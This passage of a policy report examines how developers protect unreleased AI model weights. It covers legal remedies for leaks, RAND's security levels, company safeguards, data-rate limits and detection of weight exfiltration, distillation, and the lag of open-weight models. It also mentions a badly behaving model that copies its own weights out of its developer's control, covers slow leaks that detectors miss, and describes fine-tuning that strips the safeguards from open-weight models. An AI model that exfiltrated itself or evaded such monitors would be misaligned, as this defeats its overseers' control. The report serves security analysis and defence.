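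The low range may matter in cases of stolen weights. American sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on financial loss, and Google still had its documents. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Someone caught with a developer's weights before using them could make the same argument, however much the weights had cost to train.

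An outside intruder also commits the crime of breaking into a computer. That charge is harder to apply to insiders. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who took money to search a database had not broken the federal hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database. All EU countries must make hacking a crime, but the Trade Secrets Directive covers only civil claims, so the criminal penalties for a disloyal employee vary from country to country.

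### One leaked file, four holders

Suppose an American developer installs a closed model on a customer's servers. One of the customer's engineers copies the weights and uploads them to a model-sharing site under a false name, with an MIT licence attached. A software company in Ohio and a start-up in China both believe the licence and download the weights for use in a product.

If the developer can identify the engineer, it can sue her for taking its trade secret. A court can order her to delete her copies and pay damages, though she is unlikely to have enough money to cover the loss. The customer may be a better defendant if its contract required it to keep the files safe. Prosecutors could charge the engineer with theft, but they would have to prove that she meant the secret to benefit someone economically. She might argue that she gained nothing and only wanted the model to be free, and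 it is unclear how a court would treat that argument.

The hosting site will probably remove the files if the developer sends a copyright notice, because American law protects sites that respond promptly to such notices. If the uploader files a formal objection, the site can restore the files after about two weeks unless the developer sues. In that lawsuit, the developer would have to argue that copyright covers its weights, and might lose. Meta stopped sending notices over LLaMA after copies spread and people began to contest the notices, according to Henderson and Lemley. The United States has no equivalent procedure for trade secrets, and a 1996 law may protect the site from lawsuits over what its users post. In the EU, the developer could base its notice on the trade secret, since the Digital Services Act covers illegal content in general.

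The company in Ohio has no contract with the developer, and its MIT licence gives it no rights because the engineer had no right to grant it. It isn't liable under trade-secret law for what it did before it knew, or should have known, where the model came from. A company that had downloaded a descendant of miqu from a page that warned of its leaked origin could hardly claim ignorance. If the developer writes to the Ohio company to explain the model's origin, further use may become unlawful, provided the weights are still secret by then. An EU court could let a company in this position pay compensation instead of withdrawing its product. Copyright would make the biggest difference here, because a company can infringe it without knowing.

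The start-up in China may be just as innocent. If it knows the weights were stolen, American trade-secret law can apply to its conduct abroad, provided part of the theft took place in the United States. But an American judgment is of little use against a company with no American assets, so the developer might have to sue in China under Chinese law. Criminal cases are no easier. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped an economic espionage case against the Chinese company Pangang after 15 years. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes criminal prosecution as often the hardest way to get a result against a foreign competitor, and civil suits and economic measures as alternatives.

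The US government can also impose sanctions without winning a trial. In October 2026 it sanctioned Zhisuan and four companies connected with one of its investors, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the companies' shares or debt. That could hurt an investment firm, but a start-up with no American investors might be barely affected, and it would still have the weights.

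## How well are unpublished weights guarded against theft?

Courts can rarely undo a theft once weights have spread, so developers of closed models depend mainly on preventing theft. Anthropic claims to protect its weights against most criminals and corporate spies, but not against a determined state or an employee who works with the weights. OpenAI describes similar protections, including some against insiders, but does not say which outside attackers they are meant to stop. Neither company appears to have published an independent test of whether a skilled team could copy its weights.

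### Who would steal a model?

A rival state has the most uses for a stolen model, from surveillance to speeding up its own AI research, and probably has the computers to run one. But the theft would give it one finished model and little help in building the next. Banerjee points out that weights reveal a model's design but not much about how its developer trained it. He thinks another country might pay more than $100 million for a copy, but doubts a copy would be worth that much if open-weight models are only a few months behind.

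A competing company that stole a model could study its design and train its own model on as many of the stolen model's outputs as it wanted. It would struggle to sell the stolen model openly, because the developer might recognise it and sue. The temptation to steal is therefore greatest for a company beyond the reach of courts in the developer's country.

Criminals would like a model that never refuses to help with fraud or hacking. But running a model of K3's size takes several servers full of expensive chips, so many groups would probably find it easier to demand a ransom for the files or sell them.

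An insider may act for any of these parties, out of a grievance, or from a belief that the model should be free. Insiders are dangerous because they already have access that others must gain. Banerjee also lists the model itself as a possible thief, since a badly behaved model might copy its own weights to machines outside its developer's control.

Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation may make stealing weights more tempting, because they make it harder to get a model's unrestricted help by other means. Anthropic expects this effect, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

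### RAND's five levels

The usual terms for describing weight security come from the American research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and divided attackers into five classes by skill and resources. They defined five security levels, each meant to stop one class of attacker and all weaker classes.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
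|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Strong logins, access records, up-to-date software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, a watch on every copy, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, an insider programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
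| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The researchers also list 38 routes an attacker might take to a company's weights, in nine groups. Four groups concern ordinary computer security: unauthorised software, stolen logins, flaws in the login system and ways around the main defences. The other five cover weaknesses specific to AI systems, access to protected data and networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of staff.

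A defence that stops one group of attackers may do nothing against another. Encrypting a file gives little protection against a bribed administrator who holds the key. Eight of the 38 routes are probably open to states but not to the three weaker classes of attacker, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that it was infeasible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states. Developing and installing the necessary measures might take around five years and would probably require help from national security agencies.

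These are expert opinions, and the experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND offers the levels as rough benchmarks and does not certify companies against them, so a developer's claim to have reached SL3 rests largely on its own assessment.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI claim

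Anthropic protects its more capable models under a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its February 2026 risk report describes ten of the standard's controls. A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights, staff devices run only approved software, and people with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. The company aims these controls at criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies.

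The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten other groups with similar resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people with standing access to systems that process the weights, or the right to request temporary access. Those are the employees best placed to copy a model. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so Anthropic claims less protection against them than SL3 does.

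Until May 2025, this exclusion explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's (2026) online version history of the policy. The company widened the exclusion about a week before it first applied ASL-3 to a model.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* goes further and states that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could stop the most capable governments from stealing their weights. The company is frank about its own defences, but it is unlikely to know its competitors' defences in detail.

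Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could stand in for scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but the company doesn't promise to reach that level alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company reasons that some commitments make sense only if other developers match them, because otherwise Anthropic might fall behind.

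OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs and the screening of employees and contractors. OpenAI also restricts outgoing connections by default on the systems where its models run. The framework lists insiders as a threat but does not name a RAND level or a class of outside attacker. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, outsiders therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had missed its security target or had never aimed to stop such an attacker.

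OpenAI tightened its security requirements in August 2026 while preparing GPT-6 Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities. SecurityBrief Asia reported that the company added stronger protection and encryption for weights and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

### What have outsiders checked?

OpenAI undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits and holds an ISO 27001 certificate, and Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme with the same standards. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an independent accountant checks whether a company's controls worked as described over a period of months. ISO 27001 is a standard for how a company manages security risks. Both are decent evidence that a company isn't careless, but neither shows whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights. OpenAI also has outsiders attack its systems to find weaknesses, but its framework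 doesn't include the results.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. A reviewer with the full text could learn much more than the public, because in the August report Anthropic blacked out caveats to six of its ten weight-security controls without showing which six.

The most pointed outside criticism concerns the cloud companies. Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Google sells a competing model. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are no safer than the companies that host them. It interprets Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate spies as covering spies at those companies too, and argues that Anthropic probably could not keep that promise. The argument is plausible,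 but it is inferred from public documents, and its author had not inspected the systems. A senior security officer at Anthropic replied with a note that the author was unsure how to interpret.

Two of Anthropic's failures are a reason to be cautious about written policies. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors used several Claude models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. They could do this for several weeks, until Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026. Anthropic reported that nobody took any weights.

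In the other failure, Anthropic ran its contractors' traffic for nearly a year without blocking filters for biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Neither case involved the theft of weights, but both show that a gap in a serious company's defences can last a long time before anyone there notices.

### How the defences work

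The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them. Most researchers need to use a model but not read its files, so a developer can give them a program that only passes requests to the model. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

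Commercial success makes weights harder to protect, because a company with millions of customers needs copies of its model in many data centres. Anthropic says protecting weights is getting harder partly because it is expanding to new providers with uneven security.

Weights also need protection while the model is running. Encryption protects them in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing uses hardware features to keep the decrypted weights unreadable to other software on the machine, and ideally to the machine's owner as well. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, although it was not ready for large-scale use in 2024. If it works as intended, a host could run a model without being able to read its weights, which would address much of the complaint about cloud companies.

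Insider programmes combine screening, training and monitoring with rules that prevent anyone from acting alone. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's confidential documents for about eleven months, which gives some idea of how long an employee can go on copying. At SL4, RAND adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. Measures of this sort were among the most controversial with its experts, partly because they might affect a company's culture.

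Anthropic has also planned to use decoy files that look like model weights. No employee has a legitimate reason to open one, so opening one is a sign of attempted theft.

If a developer hides a slightly different pattern in each copy of the weights, it can work out after a theft whose copy leaked, but only if the thief publishes the file. Such marks are cheap, and they may deter a customer or employee who expects the developer to trace the leak.

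### A limit of 10 gigabytes a day

Model weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are so large. Stealing a large model requires moving terabytes of data, whereas an engineer can memorize a research idea. Anthropic and others therefore limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold their weights.

Suppose a developer lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave those systems, and a thief wants a model of 1.4 terabytes, the size of K3 at 4 bits per weight:

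1,400 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes a day = 140 days

Without the limit, a fast connection would carry the same files in a few hours. Compressing the files first can shorten the 140 days.

The delay can help stop the theft only if somebody notices the copying. RAND reports that most intrusions by the most capable groups last for years before anyone discovers them, so a thief could plausibly go unnoticed for 140 days. Still, the developer has months to spot a steady, unexplained flow of data. The stolen model will also be almost five months older by the time the copy is complete, which matters because developers replace their best models often.

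A limit like this is much easier to impose on a research network than on the servers that handle public requests. At about four bytes per token, 10 gigabytes of text is 2.5 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. A popular chatbot produces far more than that in a day, so a strict limit would cut off paying customers. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether developers could restrict output without seriously harming legitimate use.

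Developers could instead check outgoing data for stolen weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes verifying that outgoing text is what the model would have produced, and recommends allowing a message out only in reply to an incoming one.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) turns this into an alarm that can run after every response while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. In tests on four models, it quickly caught simpler attempts but failed to catch some very slow leaks, of a few hundredths of a bit per token, within 250 responses. At that rate, leaking 1.4 terabytes would take hundreds of trillions of tokens, so the leaks it misses threaten small secrets, such as passwords, much more than the weights.

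Anthropic has built a prototype system that runs on live traffic and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights, according to its October 2026 safety roadmap.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect those models, and the buildings and machines they run on, against cyberattack. Companies can sign a more detailed code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers not backed by a state. They must also report serious breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days.

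The code's security duty ends when a developer publishes the weights. It also does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption is sensible, since a thief could download the better model instead.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A company that discovered a theft by a foreign state might therefore not have to report it under this rule if no one had been hurt.

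New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments made it similar to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

These rules mostly require a company to choose a standard, describe it and keep to it, and none requires a particular RAND level. OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy both California and EU rules, and the public version is a summary of the document that the EU code requires. The full document may name the outside attackers that the summary leaves out. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that also covers weight security.

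### The cost in research speed

Strong security slows research because it has to restrict the people who need to work with a model every day. Under RAND's SL5, a company would not connect an outside device to its isolated network, even to repair a critical fault in a running service.

In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built a prototype of its main working systems under extreme security and was running real workloads on it to measure the loss of productivity, though its roadmap gives no figure for that loss. The company had put less effort into comparable physical protection. It planned to run some models on isolated systems soon.

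OpenAI's experience gives a rough idea of how much computing power and time stronger security takes. SecurityWeek describes OpenAI's new monitoring of models as a "substantial compute tax", and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company paused its largest planned run of one kind of training while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI took these steps largely to contain models that act on their own, so only part of the extra computing and delay comes from protecting weights. Even so, few companies will accept delays like these for long if their competitors don't.

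### Should the state help?

A company trying to keep out a foreign intelligence service faces an opponent with a national budget. The US Defense Department set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, according to RAND. Government agencies also know about attacks that never become public, and have long experience vetting staff and running isolated networks. If a government required the same protection of every developer, no company would be at a disadvantage to domestic competitors for adopting it.

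The objection is that the state could end up controlling the model. A government that decides who gets security clearance can keep out researchers it distrusts, including many foreigners. If it also runs the building, it can decide who uses the model and perhaps when the company may release it. The government might even steal the weights itself. RAND's analysis assumes a foreign attacker, but its researchers warn that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against targets at home.

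Anthropic supplies Claude Gov, a family of models that refuse fewer national security requests, on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user needs a security clearance, and as of February 2026 Anthropic did not monitor what they did with the models. Anthropic set this up to serve a customer, not to protect its weights, but a developer that moved its main models into similar facilities could also end up unable to see how people use them.

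The objection is stronger for some kinds of government help than for others. A company can still make every decision about its model if it accepts warnings about attackers, copies the design of a secure data centre or lets government hackers test its defences. It gives up far more control if it must keep the weights in a state facility or allow only state-approved people to work on them. RAND's SL5 comes close to this, since it would require protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. A law could limit what agencies may demand in return for their help, but a company that needs the government's permission to access its own model would find it hard to insist on those limits.

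## If the weights stay secret, does the capability stay with the company?

A company that keeps its weights secret usually keeps the capability to itself for only a few months. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the capability lag, the time open-weight models take to match what the best closed models could do, at three to seven months. Even if no one steals the weights, competitors can train on the closed model's answers, learn how its developer built it, or work out similar methods themselves, and then release a model of similar ability for anyone to download.

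### How distillation works

A company that wants to distil a stronger model (the teacher) sends it a large number of requests and saves the answers, usually discarding the bad ones. It then trains its own model (the student) on the requests and answers. At each step of a saved answer, the student gives a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's choice more likely. In symbols, training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

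−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

Here x is the request, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives to each. A token adds 2.3 to the sum if the student gives it a probability of 10 per cent, but only 0.1 if the probability is 90 per cent.

A developer distilling its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens it didn't output. An outside customer usually sees only the text, so the student learns less from each answer. Text alone can still be enough, as it was for Stanford's Alpaca, which needed only 52,000 examples.

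The teacher can also invent tasks or grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers to a task, and training reinforces those that score well. A student trained this way learns from its own answers instead of copying the teacher's text, so it may find solutions the teacher would not have written.

Distillation mostly transfers the skills that the requests call for. A million coding problems will improve a student's programming much more than its knowledge of medicine. The student's developer doesn't get the teacher's design, training data or external filters, and it still needs a good model to start from and the chips to train it. Whether the student learns to refuse dangerous requests depends largely on what its developer includes in the training.

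### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, most of them by MiniMax, one of the three.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
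| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, tool use, operating a computer, understanding images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It alleges that the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

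Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

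These details make the accusation fairly credible, but Anthropic's post contains no logs that an outsider could check, and Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and supports American limits on chip exports to China. A count of requests can't establish Anthropic's claim that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. A better test would compare a model trained on Claude's answers with the same model trained without them, which Anthropic's post doesn't do.

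This is a small amount of text for AI training. If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, 16.5 million would total 33 billion tokens, about 0.33% of a 10-trillion-token training set. But a company would probably use these answers late in training, when a small amount of good data can change a model a lot. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are nearly three times as many as Stanford used to train Alpaca.

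Less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to the Japanese technology site @IT (2026). Distillation can't account for all of K3, because Moonshot still had to design a very large and unusual model and train it. It might account for some of K3's skill at coding and using tools, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

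Developers generally object that distillation breaches their terms of service, not their copyright, but American courts may not enforce terms that ban building competing models.

Technical defences can make distillation slower and more expensive. Anthropic has built programs to detect suspicious patterns of requests, tightened checks on the kinds of account that distillers most often exploit, and shared information with other developers. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. This is difficult because any answer a customer can read can also be used to train a model. To prevent distillation completely, a developer would have to stop offering the model to outsiders.

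### Ideas are harder to guard than files

A company also has to protect what its researchers know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its techniques are spread across source code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to reveal one. A limit on outgoing data can delay the theft of weights for months, but it would not hinder leaks this small.

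Better techniques can greatly reduce the computing power a developer needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 1,000 chips at the start would take 125 two years later. A rival whose methods were two years out of date would therefore need eight times as many chips to get the same result in the same time.

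Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways that insights can leak. The experts they consulted considered human spying and weaknesses in staff and procedures highly feasible routes even for the least capable attackers. Some of the leaks that worry them involve no spy, as when an employee says too much at a conference or party.

Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. They propose five security levels. The lowest two are close to ordinary good practice, and the highest two might require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. Dividing knowledge this way would probably slow research more than guarding weights does, because researchers can't improve a training method without knowing what it is.

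A company can also reveal an idea by selling a product that depends on it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI kept the details of its method private, but competitors now knew that the approach worked and was worth devoting chips to. DeepSeek published R1 four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on a test of unusual programming problems, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, though it had not fully caught up. GPT-4 had kept its lead for longer, with open-weight models taking more than a year to match it on the same test.

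### How long is the lag?

Epoch AI, an American research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been three months behind the best models on average since the start of 2023. In May 2026 it put the average for 2026 so far at four months.

To get the second figure, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May. It then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better, and counted the time since. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times using random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. This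 rule is generous to open-weight models, and when Epoch instead required them to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

Kimi K2.6 shows how much the measured lag depends on the method. It scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when Moonshot published it on 20 April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. On the stricter rule, K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind on the day it came out, and at least six months behind by late May. A lag measured only on release days will look shorter than Epoch's daily average, because it leaves out the wait for the next open-weight model.

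yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, measured release days, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, matched a closed model that was 3.4 months older. It scored 51, while the best closed model by then scored 60.

Two government bodies ran their own tests of GLM-5.2. One of them, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The model's hacking skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

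*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on simulated company networks. On one that requires a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The networks also had no defenders.

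Later estimates are similar. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind closed models in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. The newest figures, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

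| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
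| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, two models | 93 and 177 days |

These numbers show no clear trend. AISI's gap in hacking narrowed from the 6–10 months it had measured for most of 2025, while Epoch's general gap widened slightly. The differences between methods are about as large as the changes over time.

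The lag also covers only models that anyone can download. Other closed developers often catch up much sooner. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 slightly exceeded the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch's index 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro was released. None of these estimates separates independent work from distillation or leaked ideas, so they can't show how long catching up would take through independent work alone.

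### Why the true lag may be longer or shorter

Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look better than they are. Developers can tune a model to do well on public questions, and Epoch reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a test that Z.ai could not have seen.

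CAISI's detailed results also illustrate why easy tests are little help in comparing good models when nearly all of them score above 90 per cent. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61.

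Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over its release. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration. By contrast, they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic so much money, which suggests that matching a closed model's test scores means more now than it did then.

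The lag may also be longer because Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and a closed developer may have a better one that it hasn't released.

Other problems bias the estimates in the opposite direction. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI tested the closed models with their external safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, so an older open-weight model may be more useful to them for tasks the safeguards block.

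Many users care less about the lag than about whether a model is good enough. The research firm RedMonk, whose analysis @IT summarises, uses the closed models of November 2025 as one possible threshold and thinks open-weight models reached it between April and July 2026. A business that needs only that level has little reason to care how much better the newest closed model is.

### What does a thief gain over someone who waits?

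Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 March, and an open-weight model of similar ability appears four months later, on 1 July. The table compares a rival who waits for the open-weight model with four thieves who start copying the company's weights at different times. Two of the thieves can copy all the weights within a day, while the other two can move only 10 gigabytes a day and need 140 days.

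| What the rival or thief does | When it has the ability | Gain over waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Copies everything on 1 January | 1 January | 6 months |
| Copies everything on 1 March | 1 March | 4 months |
| Starts on 1 January at 10 gigabytes a day | 21 May | 41 days |
| Starts on 1 March at 10 gigabytes a day | 19 July | None; 18 days too late |
| Waits for the open-weight model | 1 July | – |

The rival who waits takes no legal risk and probably gets working code and a licence too. The table leaves out that anyone can pay to use the closed model from 1 March, which reduces the thief's gain. In January and February, stolen weights offer an ability that nobody outside the company can buy. After that, they mainly offer privacy and freedom from safeguards and bans.

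A six-month head start with the model could be very valuable to a thief that uses it for AI research. If the model doubled the speed of the thief's researchers, they would do a year's work in that time, and they would keep the six-month gain after everyone else had a similar model. This assumes that the thief has enough chips both to run the model and to test the ideas it helps produce. Few thieves other than states would have that many.

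### When are weights most worth guarding?

Security preserves a developer's lead longest when the model hasn't been released. Outsiders can't distil it, and competitors may not know what it can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal part of how a developer improved them, so a thief could gain some of the developer's techniques as well as the model. A company that keeps its best model for internal use therefore needs its strongest protection before the public has heard of the model.

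Dangerous skills are a reason to guard weights even if the lead will be short. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare, and a theft could remove that time. Epoch AI analysed about fifteen benchmarks and found that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing attacks that exploit software flaws. In CAISI's test of that skill, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent and GLM-5.2, published about two months later, scored 21 per cent. AISI warns that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag doesn't predict how soon an open-weight model will match a jump of that size.

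Some evidence suggests that restricted models don't keep such a lead for long. The Russian site The Geek reports that a DeepSeek open-weight model completed 73 per cent of the tasks in two simulated network attacks, against 81 per cent for Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. This is a second-hand account of one company's tests, and a small difference in scores can hide a large difference on the hardest targets.

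A lead of the same length is also worth more when models improve quickly. The average gap in Epoch's 2026 data was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress sped up and the lag stayed at four months, the gap in ability would grow, and so would the reward for stealing the newest model.

Keeping the weights secret may not keep a capability with the company permanently. Sytsma (2026) concludes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that export controls and similar measures can delay the spread of AI capabilities but may not contain them for good. Over time, a given capability can also run on more ordinary hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

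Guarding a model's weights matters least once an equally capable open-weight model is available. A thief would then be better off downloading the open-weight model, so the developer would do better to protect its newer models and the techniques it is still using to build them.

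## Does wider access to weights help attackers more than defenders?

In computer security, published weights have helped both attackers and defenders, and nobody appears to have measured which side gained more. There is much less evidence about biology, but a dangerous model could do more damage there, because a defence against a new disease can take years to develop.

Once a developer no longer controls a model's weights, the risk depends on how well the model's built-in safeguards hold up and on what attackers could have done without the model.

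### Do safeguards survive publication?

A person who holds a model's weights can usually remove its safeguards. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this takes little expertise or money, and that hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss have appeared.

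Once one person uploads an altered copy of a model, people who could not have made it themselves can download it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main risks of publishing weights. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

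Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. A hospital that trains a model to write medical notes may therefore make it easier to misuse.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome. That is still worth doing, because a safeguard that takes a skilled team several weeks to remove would stop most criminals, even if it didn't stop a state.

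### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed the model's refusals would not last, so they removed them and then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For hacking, they used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player must break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text.

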